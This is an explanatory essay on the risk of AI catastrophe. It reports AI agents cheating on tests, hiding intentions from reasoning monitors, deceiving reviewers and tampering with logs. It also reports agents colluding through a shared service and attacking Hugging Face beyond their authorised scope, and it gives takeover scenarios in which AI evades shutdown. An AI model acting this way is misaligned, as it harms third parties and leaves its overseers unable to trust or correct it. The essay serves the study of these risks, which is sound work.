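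| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Crude cheat | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Subtle cheat | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Training will suppress the crude cheat but strengthen the subtle one. Honesty scores best only if the penalty for cheating is more than 6 points, or more than 9 if the task is impossible and an honest attempt always scores 0. No penalty works against an undetected cheat. A weak model may never come up with the subtle cheat, so the problem may not appear until models improve.

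Something similar happened in an experiment at OpenAI. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025) trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They used a second model to read that reasoning and penalised the first for planning to cheat. Under heavy training of this kind, the first model learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

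A system can also learn the wrong goal from a score with no mistakes in it, if that goal fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A dog whose owner always holds a treat while saying "sit" may learn to respond to the treat instead of the word, and the owner finds out only by saying "sit" without a treat. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end.

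The fifth step relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means. Someone who wants to travel next year and someone who wants to open a café both need money, and both need to stay alive. An AI system can't finish its task after someone switches it off, so a system that understands this has a reason to prevent the shutdown. But the reason may be weak. A system whose only goal is its current task gains little from resources it could use next year, and a system with no realistic chance of resisting its developers does better by cooperating.

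### MIRI's argument from wrong goals

MIRI is nearly certain that superintelligence would mean human extinction. This view depends on an argument about goals, which *The Problem* sets out. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to be competent will also acquire goals. A system that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle does better at many kinds of task, so training favours persistence whether or not anyone wanted a system with goals. But developers can't specify which goals it gets. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception and artificial sweeteners. Many different goals would produce good behaviour in training, and they think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's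 goals would match human values. It could endanger people without disliking them, by using the energy and materials they need to live.

MIRI also expects little time to correct mistakes once systems approach human ability. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI system just by connecting more chips. MIRI thinks tests on weaker systems offer limited reassurance, because a system that can't yet overpower humans has reason to behave well. If the first system that could overpower them failed its test, the result would be catastrophic.

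The comparison with evolution shows that selection can produce unintended goals. It is weaker support for the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, because developers test their models and retrain them, and evolution had no such step. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that developers can retrain only against faults they can detect. Their confidence therefore also depends on the remaining faults being hard to detect and bad enough to kill everyone.

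### Would a capable system have dangerous goals?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes both whether the systems would have such goals and how bad the goals would be. She distinguishes a system that tends to bring something about from a utility maximiser, which always picks the action that does most for its goal and so would seek control of everything that might help. A system can run a shop's accounts well, and even make strategic plans, without looking for new and strange ways to increase profits. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unexpected methods. She argues that if maximisers are as dangerous as MIRI thinks, companies have a commercial reason not to build them.

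Grace also doubts that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. People disagree about values too, so an AI system whose values differed a little from one person's might still be within the normal human range. The danger depends on the size of the error. Image generators have learned what faces look like well enough that they rarely leave out the nose, and she expects the error to be small if systems learn values as well as that. She makes one large exception, for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

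Four years later, her first doubt is harder to maintain in full. She imagined that most demand would be for systems that turn an input into an output, like the early GPT models, but companies now sell agents that work towards an objective for hours or days. Many of these agents are still far from maximisers. Her comparison with faces has a different weakness, because a system can know what people value without acting on it. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack described the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning but carried on, so better knowledge of human values wouldn't have stopped them.

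Yann LeCun, another founder of modern neural-network research, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals competing for mates and food. They argued that machines didn't evolve that way and so have no such drive unless someone builds it in.

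This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a lust for power, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that assumption, since a system could seek power merely as a means to a mundane goal. LeCun has also proposed a different kind of AI, with objectives and guardrails that its designers build in directly. If this worked, it would remove much of the problem, but the frontier companies currently train their models in the way described above.

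### Christiano's argument from observed cheating

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a US president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, and later led AI safety work at a US government agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, though he speaks only for himself.

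Christiano argues mainly from what current models do. Present training produces models that aim for high scores, and to get those scores they increasingly cheat, lie and sometimes manipulate people. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial. Before the lectures, he told reporters that human feedback is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. His research group is working on an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

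Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50 percent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower because they won't do that, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He says he has no model or set of similar past events from which to calculate it. In September he had given figures of 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). "High" may therefore mean well below 50 percent, although he also found the months before the lecture extremely alarming.

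Christiano's version is easier to test than MIRI's. If more capable models cheated less, even when nobody was watching, his case would weaken. MIRI's case would weaken less, because MIRI expects good behaviour in weak systems to be poor evidence of how strong ones will behave. The gap in Christiano's argument is between cheating on a test and seizing power. He told BetaKit that incidents so far had caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in very powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might do irreversible harm. How far this extrapolation holds depends partly on why the models misbehave.

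### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside study of the question. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR found cheating in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. It also collected 44 incidents of misbehaviour, about 25 of which involved deception. In one, an agent that had cheated widened the error range on its result so that a human reviewer would find it plausible.

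METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises research into whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents working without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected both to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

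Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power, which is the finding most favourable to sceptics. The first four steps of the argument therefore have direct support, but the fifth, about resources and staying switched on, still depends mainly on theory.

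### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger example came two months later, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that the flaw can't be used this way in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, though they hadn't intended to set impossible tasks.

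OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

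The agents seem mainly to have been trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

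Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined the attack, though a few refused and called it unethical. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which a simple maximiser of its own score wouldn't do. This cooperation may come from training in which OpenAI rewarded agents for working together.

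At least a fifth of the agents considered tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contain small, successful tests of such tampering. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour in the research model's training. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of the system and communicated with each other without authorisation. Training had reinforced the probing, and OpenAI says this may have contributed to the attack. This is close to what the first three steps predict.

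The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence. Hundreds of agents with different tasks sought the same things, such as passwords, internet access and control of other computers. But they did so to pass a test, and nobody has reported an agent that aimed for lasting power. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely.

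Other questions remain open because OpenAI limited what the outside team could study. The agreed scope excluded the agents' use of message boards in training, which had gone on since May, and an incident on 19 July in which they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It also excluded how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should cover both questions, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them, since it had taken part in the attack.

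### Was it only a faulty set-up?

The incident can also look like an ordinary security failure, because OpenAI gave hacking agents impossible tasks, put them behind a flawed barrier and didn't watch them closely. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in monitoring and the missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. In an early account by Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

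OpenAI's own analysis gives this reading a lot of support. It had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking requests, because it was measuring hacking ability. Other protections that its customers' agents work under were missing too, and OpenAI later tested what they would have done:

| Missing safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |
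| The instructions and software used with ChatGPT | They can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure |
| Automatic review of risky actions | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |

The company responsible for the incident made these findings in hindsight, but they are still good evidence that better precautions would have prevented this particular attack.

The set-up gave the agents an opportunity and a motive to cheat, but it doesn't fully explain their behavior, because they also had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and spent days trying to get around them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Agents will also face impossible tasks outside tests, because customers will sometimes ask for things that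 can't be done, and a safe agent has to tell them so.

A large reduction in the rate of misbehaviour may also be too small when there are many agents. Suppose that 5 percent of agents would attack outside systems if the usual protections were missing, and 0.05 percent would if they were in place. Among 20,000 agents, the protections would reduce the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. The message board that led to the Hugging Face attack began with a single agent asking for help. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

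### Models that recognise tests

Developers rely on tests to find misaligned behaviour, but these tests are less useful if a model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The models in that study are now old, and nothing suggests that newer ones are worse at recognising tests.

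There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI models to consider rules against hidden misbehaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and further experiments showed that they misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

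A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a scenario is staged may play along and do things it wouldn't otherwise do. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment and took its incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. The Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test, but some also recognised that they were attacking a real company.

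### Are the methods improving?

Monitoring is currently the most promising safeguard. METR found that the most advanced models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so another model can read it and report misbehavior. One of METR's researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, a monitor reading the researcher's notes would have noticed almost at once, and a model that has to plan in writing would be exposed in the same way.

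Developers could lose this advantage, because OpenAI's experiment with penalties shows that training against the monitor can make a model's reasoning less honest, and because future models may not need to reason in words. For now, OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

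OpenAI is also introducing graders that look at how an agent completed its task and give credit for reporting that a task is broken. In the earlier example, if an honest report on an impossible task scored 0.5 instead of 0, the penalty needed to make honesty the better choice would fall from 9 points to 4. That helps, but someone still has to detect some of the subtle cheats.

Developers hope that AI systems will eventually do much of this research themselves, and Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers in August 2026. AI could be very useful for work that people can check easily, such as trying hundreds of training methods and measuring how often the resulting models cheat on known tests. It is less useful for judging whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. In the Hugging Face investigation, the team couldn't have read so many records in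 six days without AI, but it thought a competent person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes.

So far, improvements in alignment haven't clearly kept up with the models. OpenAI said in August that it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models. A month later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company's tests found the problem before release, but its training hadn't removed it.

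## How could loss of control or misuse become a catastrophe?

GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in a company's internal tests, which is far less serious than mass death or the end of human control. People who expect a catastrophe have described five ways it could happen: an AI takeover, a biological or cyber attack by people using AI, a seizure of power by a small group, a gradual loss of human influence, and a war provoked by the AI race. None of these has happened, so the evidence concerns only individual steps in each scenario, and some steps are much better supported than others.

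### AI takeover

In his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, Christiano explained how AI systems might overpower human institutions. Put together with his other remarks that month, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems do most AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. Within months, the systems go from moderately useful to superhuman.
3. Some of them pursue goals that nobody intended, and gain control of the computers they run on.
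4. They gain power in the outside world.
5. People try to shut them down and fail.

His evidence for the early links is recent progress. According to Infobae, he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. A year ago AI systems did fewer than 2 percent of these jobs acceptably, and now they do about 40 percent. He puts the chance of sustained acceleration at around two-thirds, up from one-half two months earlier, though he has low confidence in the data. Judging by progress since 2018, he said, the world could have billions of AI systems within four years, all better than the best humans at everything and much faster at thinking (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). In an interview a week later, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers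 don't slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

For the fourth link, Christiano lists advantages in hacking, persuasion and politics, drones and robots, and new weapons. Hacking requires the least extrapolation because AI agents have already broken into companies, while robots require the most because people still run most factories and armies. But one advantage can partly replace another. For example, a system that can persuade people to work for it needs fewer robots. Christiano expects such a system to recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people.

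### Could people switch it off?

To shut down a dangerous AI system, people have to notice the danger, agree to act and then stop the machines. Christiano thinks each of these steps could fail. In lecture quotations collected by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he imagines a government taking drastic steps against an AI system while the system spreads confusion, leaving ordinary people unable to tell whether the AI was the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI. BetaKit also reports that he sees a disadvantage in not using AI while other people, companies and countries do, which would make many people reluctant to give it up.

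Stopping an AI model also takes more than unplugging one machine, because companies run the same model in many data centres, and a model that can copy itself might be running somewhere its developer doesn't control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving model can't break, disable or avoid by copying itself. He says in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that this is technically difficult but essential.

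The security entrepreneur Zack Korman is more confident. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with Liron Shapira, he argues that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that people then get a chance to stop whatever caused them. If a company lost control of its systems, he says, a government could bomb the data centre. Shapira replies that he doesn't see anyone at the AI companies holding a big red button to shut the systems down.

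The Hugging Face attack supports both of them. OpenAI stopped the agents, but only after missing the early signs. Christiano fears that a similar incident with a far more capable model would be hard to recover from. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) says that many people probably disagree with him on this. It suggests several ways such an incident could end better: the AI might take its reward and lose interest in further control, decide that the risk wasn't worth it, or get caught while people could still repair the damage.

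### The physical world

The most detailed objection to takeover scenarios concerns step 4. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on his time as a military company commander to argue that an AI system could defeat a modern military only by taking control of the military's weapons, building its own, or persuading the military's leaders not to fight.

Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because people operate it and it isn't connected to the internet. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow software rather than frontier models. Militaries also replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense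 Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

This is strong evidence that AI couldn't seize the US military as it is now, but weaker evidence about a military that has spent years handing over work to AI. Cotra warns that governments may come to depend fully on AI systems, though Steckler doubts that this will happen soon. Secure hangars also offer little protection against his third possibility, in which an AI system deceives or blackmails the people who give orders instead of operating the equipment itself.

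*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes an AI takeover from beginning to end. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people had talked about a takeover but few had worked out what it would look like. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027. Its system Agent-4 becomes a superhuman researcher with goals of its own. OpenBrain finds signs of these goals but, in the version where the race continues, keeps going because a Chinese rival is close behind.

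Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The successor wins the government's trust and helps build a huge robot industry, which the United States and China both want because each fears falling behind. The two countries' AI systems then secretly cooperate on a joint successor, Consensus-1. In 2030, when Consensus-1 no longer needs people to run the economy, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

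The scenario was not a prediction that all this would happen on schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He kept 2027 in the scenario because he still thought it was the single most likely year.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but disputes how these scenarios end. Kaveh thinks they treat the physical world as if it could be hacked like a computer, and argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and that people would probably notice preparations for a simultaneous global attack.

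How soon machines could replace human industry depends heavily on how fast they can build more factories. Suppose machines that need no human help start with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity. They would need about ten doublings to match the rest. At one doubling a year, that takes a decade. At one every three months, it takes two and a half years, which is about the time AI 2027 allows. Consensus-1, an AI in that scenario, would need to run only enough of the world economy to survive. Even so, the scenario requires factories to multiply far faster than any national economy has ever grown.

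Kaveh's objection is a stronger argument against extinction by 2030 than against a takeover. An AI system that still needed people to mine copper and repair power lines would have a reason to keep them alive, but it might already have enough influence to prevent anyone from correcting it. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, but he would call it the end of human self-determination even if they survived.

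### Do many unlikely steps make a takeover unlikely?

Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that the necessary events are unlikely to all happen. If six independent events must happen and each has a 70 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 12 percent.

But the steps aren't independent. A system clever enough to deceive its developers is probably also good at deceiving generals, so if the early steps succeed, the later ones become more likely. And one failure ends the danger only if people respond well enough to prevent another attempt. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the chance that a failed attempt makes people stop such systems for good. If attempts continue until one of these happens, the probability of an eventual takeover is:

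P = s / (s + (1 − s)c)

With *s* at 5 percent, *P* is also 5 percent if every failure ends the danger. It rises to about 10 percent if half of them do, and to 34 percent if only one in ten does. Defenders may also use AI to find break-ins sooner, and may learn something from each failure that lowers *s* next time.

Korman's confidence therefore depends on a high value of *c*. The Hugging Face attack led to investigations, pauses and new monitoring, but OpenAI restarted its largest training run within weeks. An incident that killed people would probably provoke a much stronger response. A capable system might expect that response and wait until it was likely to succeed on its first attempt, which would give people fewer warnings than the formula assumes.

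### Biological and cyber attacks

People could cause a catastrophe with AI systems that do exactly what they ask. For example, someone who wants to kill many people could get a model to help, acquire the materials and skills to make a dangerous pathogen, and release it. The pathogen could then spread faster than health services can contain it.

Many people doubt that AI can supply the laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to produce an effective one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps novices do biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of the 153 participants, some could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from mid-2025, and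 the others had only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

The trial shows that the models of the time didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but they may still have helped. The percentages correspond to about four successes with AI and five without. With numbers this small, the results are statistically consistent with AI having nearly tripled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though these differences could also be due to chance.

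The result is even weaker evidence about current models, which are much more capable. They might diagnose mistakes that mid-2025 models missed, or the obstacle might be hands-on practice, which written advice can't replace. Nobody has published a similar trial with models from 2026. The original trial also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may gain more from expert advice.

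Developers publish their own risk classifications, which describe what a model could do without safeguards:

- **Biology and chemistry.** OpenAI's scale has a High level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical level for those that could open up new ones. It first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model hadn't crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.
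- **Cybersecurity.** OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI restricts the full capabilities to a small group.

The companies assess their own products, and their classifications don't measure how likely an attack is. But Anthropic's judgement concerns capable organisations rather than beginners, which is a reason not to take much comfort from the trial.

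Safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can remove its safeguards. Russell warns that within about a year such models may become capable enough that releasing one would be like handing a weapon to billions of people. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he wants chip makers to build a lock into the hardware.

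Hackers could use AI to find flaws in power, banking or hospital systems and attack many of them at once. According to an International Monetary Fund analysis reproduced by DebateUS, attackers can find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can repair it, and banks share much of the same software. For now, the most advanced hacking tools aren't widely available, and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code. The Fund expects both protections to weaken quickly.

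Causing mass death takes much more than disrupting computer systems. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A larger attack could do far more harm, especially if it damaged equipment that takes months to replace, but people can usually repair computers and go back to manual methods. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before attackers do. A cyber attack is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for example by letting someone steal a dangerous model.

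Defence against a pandemic is slow. AI may help to design a vaccine within days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate billions. A pandemic could kill a catastrophic number of people before they finished, though killing everyone would be much harder than killing hundreds of millions.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

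In the simplest version, a head of state or a company chief gets AI systems that obey only him. He uses them to plan, spy on opponents and run government departments, and later to operate weapons. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into a model before others adopt it. If governments and companies rely on a few models, a secret loyalty in one of them would exist in millions of copies.

A small group would need good control over AI to gain power through it, so progress on alignment could make this easier. According to Astral Codex Ten, power ends up with a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch in the version of AI 2027 where developers keep their systems under control. The blog predicts that this group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but still compares the result to feudalism.

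Steckler's evidence suggests that no one could soon run the US military without its two million troops, so a plotter would still need their cooperation, and they could refuse. But a coup requires less than a takeover by AI. The plotter may already hold legal authority and have some loyal units, so AI would only have to replace the people who refuse. Whether a coup leads to a catastrophe depends on whether the new regime can last indefinitely. Past dictatorships ended through war, revolt, internal rivalry or the death of the ruler, and AI surveillance would help mainly against revolt and rivals.

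### Gradual loss of influence

Humans could also lose control without any AI system wanting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to consider what people want.

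Competition could lead humans to lose control even if no AI is hostile. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that lets AI make decisions faster, and a ministry that checks every AI recommendation falls behind one that doesn't. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, and each AI system may do just what its owner asks. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, discussed the idea in the Future of Life Institute podcast *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* (2025).

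Suppose wages make up 60 of a country's total income of 100. AI triples the total to 300, but the share paid in wages falls from 60 percent to 10. Wages drop from 60 to 30, while the income of those who own companies, land and machines rises from 40 to 270. The country could easily compensate its workers, but the government now gets nearly all its money from the owners, who have more to spend on politics and can threaten to leave.

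It is doubtful that voters would let this continue. They would still have the vote, and could tax the owners or require that humans make certain decisions. Pensioners have a lot of political influence without working. Oil-exporting states are perhaps the closest comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing labour much. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

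So where institutions are strong, people can lose economic importance without losing political power. But Norway still needs its people to run the state, and its pensioners live alongside workers whom the government can't ignore. Neither example shows what happens when hardly anyone's work is needed. The result would count as a catastrophe only if people could no longer reverse it, and it may be hard to tell when that has happened.

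### War provoked by the race

This chain begins with the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, an attack on the data centres of a rival that seems close to superintelligence. The rival retaliates, and the conflict grows into a nuclear war. The attacker only has to believe that the rival is close to superintelligence, so this could happen even if the AI systems are aligned and less powerful than the attacker fears.

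Countries have launched preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Leaders have been much more careful with large powers. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, but President Johnson's government decided against it. The United States and China now both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more plausible than bombing, though it could also escalate.

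Theft could make the race more dangerous even without a war. Christiano told Patel that security at the frontier companies isn't good enough, so a model that a developer held back for safety might leak or be stolen. By the time the United States concluded that further development was unsafe, an adversary might already have the technology. Gibbs reports that he considers this one of the most likely routes to disaster.

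### Which routes depend on speed?

| Route | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | More likely, because people have less time to test systems and learn from failures |
| Biological or cyber attack | More likely if capabilities arrive before defences |
| Seizure of power | More likely, because a short lead becomes a large advantage |
| Gradual loss of influence | Possible at any speed, though voters have less time to react |
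| War | More likely, because a government may fear that waiting will leave it defenceless |

Faster AI progress would make a small lead more valuable. If AI research produced ten years of progress in one, a possibility thezvi takes from the interview, a developer three months ahead would have an advantage equal to two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. That advantage could tempt the developer's leaders to seize power, or frighten a rival government into attacking.

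The risk of misuse depends more on what AI models can do than on how quickly they gain those abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous whether it appeared in 2027 or 2035. But if better vaccines and disease monitoring will take until 2032 to build, a model that appeared in 2027 would leave people exposed for five years before those defenses were ready, while one that appeared in 2035 would arrive after they were in place.

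Factories, power stations and armies won't change ten times faster just because AI research does, so an early takeover by robots is less likely than one that works through computers and people. Superhuman systems might also exist for years while people still run most of the physical world. Whether that would give people time to regain control depends on how much they had come to rely on those systems for advice.

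## Could AI advance this fast without a disaster?

People may have time to keep AI under control if they go on running factories, power grids and armies long after AI systems surpass them at research. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. By calling AI normal, they mean that it will change society gradually, through choices that people make, and that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that he expects the change to take decades.

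### Why a new capability takes time to change the world

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often lump together as AI progress. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
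| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | An AI code editor | Developers find many faults only in real use |
| Adoption | People decide to use the products | Individuals write simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be costly |
| Diffusion | Organisations and laws change to make full use of them | Software tailored to each user | Many people have to agree, and regulators may have to approve |

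The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times to learn. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra says such delays arise because developers have to wait for failures in real use and customers may not want to suffer those failures. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that if most valuable work is like driving, each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use.

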